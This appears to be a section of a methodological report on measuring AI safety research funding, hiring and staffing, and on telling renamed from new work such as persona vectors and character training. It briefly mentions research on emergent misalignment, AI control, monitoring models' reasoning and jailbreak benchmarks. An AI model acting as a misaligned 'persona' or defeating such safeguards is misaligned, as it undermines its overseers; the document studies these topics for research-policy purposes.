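The funder has since given much larger totals. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and expected over $1 billion for 2026. Those totals cover technical safety, security and field-building. For technical safety alone, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025. Subtracting one series from the other gives the rest:

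| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4-fold |
| Security and field-building | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6-fold |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1-fold |
| Technical share | 27% | 45% | |

The analyst's $28 million is $140 million less than the $168 million total for 2024. Most of that gap, $122 million (87%), is there because the analyst counted only technical safety. The other $18 million comes mostly from the unfinished year and from grants the database didn't yet list. If the funder had approved grants at a steady rate, it would have committed about $35 million to technical safety by the end of September. Roughly $11 million of the gap would then be grants still to come, and $7 million would be grants missing from the database.

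Growth also depends on which funding is counted. Technical safety funding more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the wider total doubled. The technical share rose by 17 percentage points, which is a shift towards technical safety if both documents define it in the same way. But the totals cover broad programmes, so they don't show whether any of the new technical money went to persona-framed work.

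The figure for 2026 is still a forecast, and the funder's expectations have changed a lot during the year. In the March letter, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. It then committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. A count that ended in July would have missed these commitments.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives an outside estimate of $409 million for 2025, the sum of the grants listed under two of Coefficient Giving's funds: $324.3 million from Navigating Transformative AI and $85.0 million from Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities. This is 17% above the funder's own figure of $351 million. As a measure of safety research, the estimate is too high because it includes AI policy grants and probably some grants on risks other than AI, and too low because it omits unlisted grants. These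 errors partly cancel out, so the two figures are not as close as the 17% gap suggests.

The number of entries also suggests that the list is incomplete. The March letter mentions more than 200 technical safety grants, yet the whole Navigating Transformative AI list, which also covers policy, has only 189 entries for 2025. Some of the difference may come from entries that group several grants together.

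Even totals for past years can change. Between mid-September and 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund suspects that the funder changed the dates or categories of some grants. Delays affect the current year's totals much more. By the start of November, the two funds listed $287 million for 2026, less than the funder had committed in August. Three known grants totaling about $240 million were missing: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians.

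### When a grant counts

Large grants often last several years, and analysts can count them in different ways. In the September post, Coefficient Giving describes a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. An analyst who counts the whole grant in the year it was approved records $68 million in 2026 and nothing in the next two years. Spreading it evenly gives about $23 million a year.

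The renewal is more than double what the funder gave Epoch over the previous four years, so the earlier support averaged less than $8.5 million a year. If it was close to that limit, funding rose more than eightfold under the first rule and a little under threefold under the second.

Approval dates are better for testing whether funders changed their priorities, because they show when funders made decisions. Spreading each grant over its term is better for estimating how much research a field could afford each year. This method requires records from before the first year studied, because a three-year grant approved in 2020 still paid for work in 2022. Totals for the latest years also remain incomplete until funders have approved all the grants that will pay for work in those years.

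The 2024 analysis may have had this problem too. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* reproduces the record of a $1.25 million grant meant to last two years. Counting the whole grant in 2022 assigns nearly two years of later spending to that year. If many grants from 2022 also covered several years, the fall in approvals by 2024 would overstate the fall in the money researchers had to spend.

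Resolution's grant exceeds everything Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety in 2025, so it is large enough to reverse a trend by itself. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to make its own grants, so some of this money could appear again in another list.

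Imagine a funder that spent $30 million of its $150 million on persona-framed work last year, a share of 20%. This year, it gives $60 million to persona-framed work and $180 million to other research, and then adds a grant like Resolution's. The persona share depends on how the analyst treats that grant:

| Treatment of the $160 million grant | Persona funding | Total funding | Persona share |
|---|---|---|---|
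| Leave it out | $60 million | $240 million | 25% |
| Count all of it as other research | $60 million | $400 million | 15% |
| Count only the $108 million base as other research | $60 million | $348 million | 17% |
| Spread it over four years as other research | $60 million | $280 million | 21% |
| Count all of it as persona-framed work | $220 million | $400 million | 55% |

The share rises in three rows and falls in two. The last row is the least reasonable, because personas are only one of the areas Resolution plans to explore. But a classifier that allows only one topic per grant could produce that result. Analysts should report the share with and without the largest grant, and the number of grants in each category.

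Approving a grant doesn't guarantee payment. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers grants from January 2022 to April 2023 by the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave mostly small grants to individuals and new projects. It reports $13.0 million in recommended funding and $12.16 million in payments across 327 grants. The top of the same page gives a total of $12.6 million and a payout date of 1 April 2023. A program that relied on that date would assign 16 months of grants to a single day.

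### Missing and thin records

Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains some of the gaps in its grant lists. The funder usually adds a grant within a few months, but it may wait for the recipient to announce it first. In rare cases it keeps a grant private because publicity could endanger the recipient or make the work much less effective. This is more likely for politically sensitive projects than for research on a model's character, so the omissions probably distort totals for policy work more than those for technical research.

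The information about each grant has also changed. From 2012 until mid-2025, Open Philanthropy wrote a short page about most of its grants. For example, it explained that the research group Timaeus wanted to use a mathematical theory of learning to understand how training data affect a model's behaviour on new inputs. A classifier could sort that grant by topic, but an entry with only a recipient, an amount and a date would be much harder to classify. Some later records still have a description, but a topic could appear to shrink after mid-2025 because the classifier recognises fewer of its grants.

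The simplest remedy is to classify every grant using only the information available in all years. This makes the early data less accurate but the errors more consistent across years. Alternatively, the analyst could look up each recipient's own description of its later grants, which takes longer and works badly for organisations with several projects.

Programme names can cause breaks too. The Alignment Research Center record has the tag "Navigating Transformative AI", but its text uses the older programme name, "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". An analyst who combined an old download with a new one and filtered both by the new name would lose the early grants and report a large rise.

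Grants funded by other donors may cause another break in the data. In early 2025, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's database generally excluded grants it advised on but that Good Ventures, its main backer, didn't pay for. Other donors accounted for about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Separate lists for each fund have since replaced the single database, so anyone combining the old database with the new lists has to check whether both exclude these donors' grants.

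General-support grants have no research topic. The Alignment Research Center could use its $1.25 million grant for any of its work, and the record describes the organisation's research only broadly. An analyst can divide such a grant among topics according to the recipient's staff or publications, but that introduces the errors in those sources. Putting it in a separate "unassigned" category is more honest, though that category may be larger than the topic of interest.

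Even a grant with a stated purpose can cover several kinds of work. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces a September 2025 record of a $28.7 million grant over three years. It funds a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs. If each grant could be assigned only one topic, either all of the money or none of it would count as technical research.

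Recipients can keep their grants out of the records too. In the LTFF report, 52 grantees (16% of the total) asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which came to $1.41 million, or 12% of the money. If persona-framed work made up 5% of the remaining $10.75 million, its share of all payments could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the unreported grants were for such work, to 16%, if all were. The real figure is probably much closer to 5%, but readers can't confirm that from the records.

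The same report shows why a change in grant topics doesn't necessarily mean the funder's views have changed. In 2020 the LTFF gave Alex Turner $30,000 to study why AI systems might seek power, a question that fits the maximiser framing. In 2023 it gave a team led by Turner $115,411 for work on steering vectors, a form of activation engineering. The second grant could count as persona-framed work under a broad definition, so the records seem to show the funder moving from one approach to the other.

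Bergal and colleagues include an explanation from Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Turner's grants and gave much the same reasons for all of them. He wrote that Turner did high-quality work and often produced surprising insights, though he disagreed strongly with the direction of most of it. The fund was backing Turner as a researcher, and Turner changed topics. Written reasons like these are better evidence than grant amounts of whether funders "turned toward" persona-framed work.

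### Other funders' records

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, publishes each recommended grant. Manifund reports that SFF recommended $34.3 million in 2025 and $63.1 million in its main 2026 round. Most of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, who is paying for $29.0 million of the 2026 total. Tallinn is paying for the other $34.1 million, so an analyst studying donors instead of funds would find that his giving through SFF had hardly changed.

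SFF can also change its recommendations after publishing them. It lowered the 2026 total by about $1.5 million within weeks of announcing it, and withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. The round's Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks aren't research topics, so the analyst still has to sort every grant by topic.

Manifund's own grants are much smaller but better explained. People post public proposals, and "regrantors", who each control a budget, decide which ones to support. Manifund publishes how much individual regrantors gave and often why, which makes the grants easier to sort by topic and may show whether a donor cared about the topic or the person. But the platform handled only about $7 million in the first ten months of 2026, so a shift among its donors would barely affect the field's total.

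Schmidt Sciences runs calls for research on particular subjects, so its grants have a clearer topic from the start, but its list of awards lags behind its calls. The foundation gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2025, and three more calls closed between May and August 2026. By 1 November it hadn't named any recipients from those calls, so a series based on the list would show nothing for 2026. The foundation has also renamed its safety programme, and the old web address no longer works.

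Government programmes often pool money from several sources. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, which has total funding of £27 million. Part of that came from companies and foundations, including $7.5 million that OpenAI pledged in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Adding OpenAI's contribution to the £27 million would count it twice, and treating the whole sum as government spending would overstate the government's contribution.

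Double counting is common because funders give to one another. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. The LTFF closed in August 2026 and planned to distribute most of its remaining money through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform whose donors also include Tallinn and Moskovitz. The same dollar could therefore appear in three funders' lists by the time it reached a researcher. Analysts can avoid this by counting money only when the first donor gives it or only when the final recipient gets it, and using the same rule for every grant.

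Recipients' announcements can also lead to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the sources of the organisation's commitments for 2025. The $28.7 million grant is almost certainly most of the $30 million total. Adding the two figures would give about $59 million, nearly twice the real amount.

Counting grants instead of dollars creates other problems. According to Manifund, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 27 grants by the start of 2026 and 1,276 by 1 November. Those 1,276 grants totalled only $9.2 million, about $7,000 each on average. In September, BlueDot took over a programme of career grants from Coefficient Giving. A count that included both funders could show a very large rise in support for individuals, while one that included only Coefficient Giving could show a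 fall.

Trace, a database that Manifund also runs, brings many of these records together. AI assigns most of its cause labels, which Manifund warns may be inaccurate, and the database includes guesses for funders that don't report their donations. For example, its estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is $47 million in total donations, but it lists individual grants for only 9% of that amount. An analyst can use the full estimate to measure the size of the field but should exclude the unlisted 91% when calculating topic shares.

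Other large funders publish less. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that covers biological and cyber risks as well as the safety of AI models. By November it hadn't published a list of the grants. When it does, they could look like a sudden rise in funding unless the analyst checks when they were approved.

Some support isn't cash. In October, NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's entire pool. But it belongs in a separate column from cash grants, because it can't pay a researcher's salary and its value depends on the price NVIDIA assigns to it.

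Investments are also easy to misclassify. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid having a financial stake in the companies. Filtering by programme could miss the investment, and sorting by recipient could make the shares look like spending on malaria.

### The labs' own spending

No grant database includes what frontier labs spend on internal safety research. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project appears in funding records because the money left the company, but the salaries of its safety researchers and the computing power they use do not appear.

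Those costs could easily exceed the grants. In the March letter, Coefficient Giving said that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. At $1 million each, 157 researchers would cost as much in pay alone as the funder committed to technical safety in 2025. If a lab moved 50 such researchers to work on its model's character, it would redirect $50 million a year, and the change wouldn't appear in any grant database.

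## Job postings and staff counts

Grant databases omit the pay of many safety researchers whose jobs labs advertise. These job postings can reveal a lab's plans before its papers do. Staff counts cover people already at work, but most published counts are guesses by outsiders.

### What a posting measures

A job posting shows that a company wants to hire, but not how large the team already is. A character team of ten people and an interpretability team of 50 look equal if each advertises five jobs. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, adds that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A single advertisement for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none.

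Postings also don't show internal transfers. A lab that moved 30 people from reinforcement learning to character work would change its portfolio without advertising a job. If it later advertised some of their old roles, its postings would suggest a move toward reinforcement learning.

Denain and Hutcheson collected the openings at four labs in early March 2026. Over the previous year, go-to-market roles (selling products and helping customers use them) had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. These figures could suggest that the labs had lost interest in research, but a lab can hire more researchers while their share of openings falls, as in this invented case:

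| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Research openings | 30 | 60 |
| Go-to-market openings | 36 | 180 |
| Other openings | 134 | 360 |
| Total | 200 | 600 |
| Research share | 15% | 10% |

Here too, an analyst needs the number of openings as well as the share. In the Epoch study, OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings overall and about 50 in research. To tell whether research openings had risen or fallen, an analyst would also need the previous year's number.

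A count made on one day is also biased toward jobs that take longer to fill, because they are more likely to be open that day. Suppose a lab posts ten research jobs and ten sales jobs every month. If research jobs stay open for six months and sales jobs for two, the careers page will show 60 research openings and 20 sales openings, a research share of 75%. If the lab then starts filling research jobs in three months, the share drops to 60%, though it is hiring as many researchers as before. Counting new postings over a year avoids this problem.

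Job postings also leave out work that a lab buys from contractors. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people who produce or label training data, but no dedicated labelling jobs at the other three labs, which tend to outsource this work or hire for it less visibly. A lab could pay a contractor to write and rate thousands of conversations for character training without listing any of that work on its careers page.

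### Job boards and company feeds

A much larger analysis covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings from the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation, and its editors list the jobs they think will do the most good. A rise in postings for one kind of job can therefore mean that employers want to hire more people for it or that the editors now value that work more.

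On the board, 39% of Anthropic's postings have the tag "research", while Denain and Hutcheson classed 12% of all its openings as research. The two figures cover different periods and the board allows several tags per job, but most of the gap is probably due to the editors leaving out sales jobs.

One employer can dominate a category and distort its figures. Labs account for 645 of the postings, and 253 of those are at Anthropic. Among public institutions, the UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of 386 jobs. Software engineering appears in 24% of public institutions' postings, but in 12% when the institute is excluded. Rapid hiring by one new institute could therefore be mistaken for a change in what governments in general want.

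The board's tags also contain a series break, because the editors put strategy jobs under "operations" until mid-2024 and then gave strategy its own tag. A chart of the strategy tag would show a jump from almost nothing to 12% of postings. The operations tag would fall at the same time from roughly 27% to 15%, judging by the analyst's totals and an attempt to correct them. Merging the two tags in every year removes the break. None of the tags names a research topic, so testing the running example would require reading the postings.

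The analyst kept "expression of interest" listings, which invite applications without a particular vacancy and can stay up for years while a lab hires nobody. The data may also count a job more than once if the employer advertised it again. The analyst thought duplicates were unlikely to affect the results much, which is reasonable for a tag with 1,571 postings, but duplicates can distort the count for a rare topic more. If a lab had three character jobs and advertised one of them every quarter for a year, the data would show six postings.

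Organisations fill many jobs through closed rounds or personal contacts and never advertise them on a job board. This probably affects senior jobs most. It could also hide the start of a new research agenda, since the first few people on a team may be colleagues or former collaborators of its leader. The topic would then appear in job postings only when the team began hiring beyond its own contacts, perhaps a year or more after the work began.

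Taking jobs directly from employers' hiring systems removes the editors' influence. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) did this on 17 June for eight safety organisations and found 69 openings, 46% of them with an explicitly senior title. But the method covers only organisations whose hiring systems publish a machine-readable feed. If a ninth organisation switched to such a system, the next snapshot would show a rise in openings even if nobody had created a job. The project reports Anthropic's openings separately because most of them aren't for safety work, which is a sensible precaution for anyone counting lab postings.

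Job titles change too. The operator of another job tracker wrote that searching only for "AI Safety Engineer" will miss about 90% of the jobs, because labs now advertise for specialists in evaluation software, red-teaming or preparedness. The operator gave no data for that figure, but a search limited to old titles would clearly miss some of the growth. The operator also had trouble classifying borderline jobs, such as building the platforms that collect human feedback, which much character training depends on.

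### Finding jobs on a model's character

No published dataset seems to identify which of labs' past job postings were for work on a model's character or behaviour. An analyst could build one from archived careers pages, recording each job's title, team, full description, and the first and last dates it appeared. The description is needed because a title such as "Research Engineer" may not show whether the job involves this work.

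The team matters because labs organise the work differently. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including the Character and Model Psychiatry teams. Its OpenAI entry has no team with a similar name, although it lists character training as a related agenda. Someone doing the same job at OpenAI might work in a team called Model Policy or in post-training. Counting only jobs in teams with "character" in their names would therefore measure how labs organise their teams. If OpenAI created a character team from existing staff, its count could rise from zero as soon as the team advertised a job.

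### Estimates of staff

Staff counts avoid many of these problems because they include people who transferred and people hired without a job posting. The best-known estimate for the whole field is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates 604 active technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 67 organisations. An earlier version estimated about 620 at 68 organisations, but a reader noticed that it listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 people. The corrected table lists it once, with 30.

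The table's staff counts are the author's intuitive guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Some seem low. The table lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member put the number at about 18. It lists 30 for Google DeepMind's safety team, which another reader thought had more than 40.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its lab figures partly on the labs' research agendas and publications, as its author explained in the comments, so the figures share some of the errors of a paper count. If a lab published less about a topic, an estimator might conclude that fewer people were working on it. When paper counts and staff estimates move together, the agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

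The table also puts each organisation in only one category. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's people as interpretability researchers, although interpretability is one of the 13 safety teams on Arb Research's list. It counts all 15 of OpenAI's under the safety of language models. Interpretability has 122 FTEs in the table, about 20% of the field. If only ten of Anthropic's 40 did interpretability, the category would have 92 FTEs, or 15%. Correcting that one row would change interpretability's share by five points, as much as the rise in the running example.

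No category covers personas. The author put the Center on Long-Term Risk, which has an empirical persona agenda, on a separate list of non-technical organisations. An analyst would have to divide every organisation's staff again by topic before using these data for the running example.

#### How the estimate treats earlier years

The estimate's growth curve has a more serious problem. The author didn't have staff numbers for past years, so the model uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it was founded. It counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started. It counts 40 at Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, although Thomas and Eli's 2022 list gave the company only about 35 technical staff of all kinds.

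This overstates staff counts in the early years and understates growth. The table implies 56 technical researchers in 2015. A reader who was in the field at the time remembered at most 30, and the author agreed that the model's figure was too high. An older version of the model started each organisation with one person and added staff at a steady rate up to the present number. Applied to the same organisations, that rule gives about 25 people in 2015.

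The choice matters even more for 2022, the first year of the running example. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the same author's 2022 post, put the number of technical researchers at about 300 at the time. Recalculating that year from the 2025 table under each rule gives very different results:

| Source of the 2022 figure | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Growth per year |
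|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 staff in every year since founding | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Estimate made in 2022 | about 300 | 604 | 26% |
| One person at founding, then steady growth | about 160 | 604 | 56% |

The true rate is probably between the extremes. The steady-growth rule gives Anthropic only 11 safety researchers in 2022, and it works badly for any organisation that hires quickly and then stops. Some of the apparent growth in the middle row comes from better coverage, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the author hadn't counted three years earlier.

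The published growth rates have the same weakness. The forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* gives the 2022 model's rate as 28% a year, whereas the 2025 analysis has 21%. Growth may not have slowed at all, because the author changed the rule for past years between the two.

The curve is useless for the running example, even if its total is roughly right. The 2025 rule keeps each organisation's staff count constant until it closes, so all the growth since 2022 comes from organisations founded in 2023 or later. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the same 85 people in the same categories every year from 2022 to 2025, so the data would show no shift at the labs whatever they had done.

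An analyst can do better by counting the people on archived team pages for each year, or by following a sample of researchers through their job histories. Both methods would miss staff who don't list themselves publicly, but neither would require the analyst to assume the answer.

#### Why another estimate is much higher

The 2025 analysis counts 90 safety FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, compared with Arb Research's rough estimate of over 500 in labs' post-training teams. Both figures can be right because the first covers teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, while the second includes everyone in post-training, whether they are making a model less sycophantic or better at writing code.

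Work on models' characters is likely to be missed under a narrow definition that covers only dedicated safety teams, but counted under a broad one that adds post-training staff. If 10 of 600 safety researchers do this work, its share under the narrow definition is 1.7%. If 50 of 500 post-training staff also do it, its share under the broad definition is 60 out of 1,100, or 5.5%. An analyst who used the narrow definition for 2022 and the broad one for 2025 would find a rise of 3.8 percentage points even if nobody had changed jobs.

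Arb Research also gives staff estimates for many narrower agendas, but the ranges are wide: 5 to 50 people for control, 10 to 50 for emergent misalignment and 10 to 100 for monitoring models' written reasoning. The number of people working on any of these agendas could double and still fall within its range. Character training, the agenda that matters most here, has no staff estimate.

### When AI agents do part of the work

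Arb Research's table puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at every major lab it covers, with the note "Not counting the AIs". That exclusion had become important by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

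An hour of agent time isn't equal to an hour of a researcher's time, because several agents may run at once and some of their output is useless. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work handed to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace. OpenAI also found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that people still set the research priorities.

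The company's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied greatly by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code that runs finished models.

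That unevenness is the main reason headcount is becoming a weaker measure of a research portfolio. If agents helped every researcher equally, shares of staff would still match shares of effort, and only the total would be wrong. But suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, ten of them on persona-framed work. Agents double the persona team's effort, because its experiments are easy to automate, and increase everyone else's by 25%. Persona-framed work then receives 20 out of 132.5 units of effort, or 15%, while its share of staff stays at 10%. This is the same five-point shift as in the running example, but the lab hasn't hired or moved anyone.

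Use of agents differs between people as well as tasks, and it is changing quickly. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on agents, while the September report put the median at just over $600 in mid-August. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. For employees in legal jobs, the increase was 13-fold. Output isn't the same as progress, but a staff count would treat a researcher in either month as the same amount of effort.

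In OpenAI's September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Readers therefore can't multiply the 3.1 ratio by an outside estimate of 15 safety researchers to find how much agents add to safety work. Safety teams may use agents more or less than the average.

Computing power can also move between projects much faster than people can. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, computing power for Astra-class models had fallen by 59% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the computing power taken from Astra-class models went to other models. Staff counts from before and after that week would have shown no change.

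If labs let reviewers publish the percentage of staff working on each topic, the labs could also include figures for agent use and computing power. OpenAI already uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' output by stage of research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. It could also sort this output by safety topic, though an analyst would still need to decide how much useful work it represents.

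## Telling new work from renamed work

Analysts sort papers, grants and jobs largely by the words in their descriptions, and those words can change when the work doesn't. Reviewers reorganise their headings, and labs advertise old jobs under new titles. A category can therefore grow just because people rename existing work. It can also grow because the research itself changes, as when people apply old methods to a new question, switch topic or enter the field.

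### Four ways a category can grow

*Appendices to the live agendas*, a 2023 companion to the first Shallow Review, has a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed dead. One entry reads "Debate is now called Critiques and ERO". In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge find the truth. A critique is a model's account of the flaws in an answer, and ERO (externalised reasoning oversight) means supervising the reasoning that a model writes out. An analyst who treated these as separate topics would see debate disappear as the other two grew. But the entry is one team's brief judgment, and a model critiquing an answer isn't quite the same as two models arguing. The list also suggests, but with a question mark, that a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra "lives on as scalable oversight".

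Old methods can also create a new category when researchers apply them to a new question. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders, an existing interpretability tool, to compare models before and after the training that made them misbehave. They found several "misaligned persona" features, one of which could predict whether a model would misbehave. The question they studied dates only from the discovery of emergent misalignment.

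The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) seems to have switched topic. It used to measure properties that might lead future AIs to cause suffering, especially through conflict. According to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, it now concentrates on understanding and steering how those properties emerge. Its *2025 Plans* had listed personas as one of several contenders for its agenda, so the choice was still open then. But in December 2025 CLR wrote that the persona agenda had motivated its past research on emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting. An outsider can't tell from this whether the idea came first or CLR later grouped older projects under it.

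Mechanistic interpretability grew partly through newcomers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how a separate community formed around that name, alongside language researchers who were already studying the insides of their models. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many of those researchers accused the new group of "rediscovering" methods that language researchers already had. The field gained people and a new label at the same time, so growth under that label overstated how much of the work was new.

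### Persona vectors and earlier steering

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper on finding character traits in a model's activations, uses nearly the same calculation as contrastive activation addition, a method from 2023. The abstract of the earlier paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), doesn't mention personas or character, so a search of abstracts for those words would find only *Persona Vectors*.

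Both methods start with examples that show a trait and examples that don't:

vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

steered activation = original activation + strength × vector

Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, which average (5, 2) in flattering answers and (1, 2) in frank ones. The vector is the difference between these averages, (4, 0). Adding half of it to an activation of (3, 6) gives (5, 6) and makes the model more flattering, while subtracting half gives (1, 6) and makes it less flattering. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

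Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences within pairs of examples, which gives the same result as subtracting the average of one side of the pairs from the average of the other. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use a single equation for both methods. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) credits the persona-vector calculation to papers from 2022 to 2024.

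The differences are in where the examples come from and what researchers do with the vector. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the later method in detail:

| | Contrastive activation addition (2023) | Persona vectors (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Multiple-choice questions, each paired with two opposite answers | The model's own responses to prompts that encourage or suppress a trait |
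| Source of the prompts | Mostly existing datasets of questions | A language model writes them from a short description of the trait |
| Where researchers measure activations | At the answer letter | Averaged over the whole response |
| Main uses | Steering | Steering, monitoring, training and screening data |

Automatic extraction made it much easier to study a new trait, but the new uses of the vector depart further from earlier work. Researchers can predict how strongly a trait will appear by measuring how far an activation points along the vector before the model starts to answer. They can add the vector during training so that the model learns less of an unwanted trait from the data. They can also use it to find training examples likely to change the model's character.

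The new method can also fail if the model won't write the examples. Zeng and colleagues couldn't extract an "evil" vector from one model because it refused to write evil responses. The 2023 method doesn't have this problem, since the researchers supply both answers themselves.

The 2023 method built on an earlier one, described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, which were also among the main traits in the persona-vector work. For these two traits, the steering mostly continues the earlier work, while the monitoring and training uses are new.

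How much growth an analyst finds therefore depends on the rule for which research counts. Both papers qualify if research only has to measure or change a general trait of a model's behaviour, but the 2023 paper does not qualify if research must also treat that trait as part of a character.

### Constitutions and character training

Character training also resembles an older method, Constitutional AI, in which a model judges possible answers against written principles and those judgments help train it. Lambert quotes Anthropic's Amanda Askell describing character training as "a variant of that pipeline". In character training, the model writes questions relevant to a trait, answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Both methods use a written text and the model's own feedback in place of human ratings.

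The text of constitutions has changed more than the procedure for training on them. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Anthropic's 2023 instructions, such as "Choose the response which is more...", with its own first-person statements, which begin "I am..." and mostly concern how the model answers. But its constitution for a model devoted to human flourishing comes from a 2023 principle, "do what's best for humanity". The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* similarly contrasts the 2022 constitution, a list of principles to sample during training, with Claude's later "soul document", which explains who Claude should be and why.

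Maiya and colleagues also added a training stage. They first trained a model to prefer answers from another model that was playing the desired character. That model then wrote 10,000 reflections on itself and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the team trained it further on those texts. The resulting characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters produced by prompts or activation steering. This can fairly be classified as a new training method built on Constitutional AI. The paper's subtitle mentions both personas and Constitutional AI, so a search for either would find it.

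### Relabelling as safety research

The word "safety" raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

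| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
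| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called this a jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. They suggested three causes: people assume that work by known safety researchers is safety work, companies want good publicity, and applicants describe their projects to suit funders. They didn't measure how common each cause was.

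A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful for comparing safety methods on one model, so the study doesn't imply that half of safety research is mislabelled. Ren and colleagues acknowledged this for the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The sycophancy result also matters for the running example. Among those 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic, so work that reduced sycophancy couldn't have been general capability research under another name.

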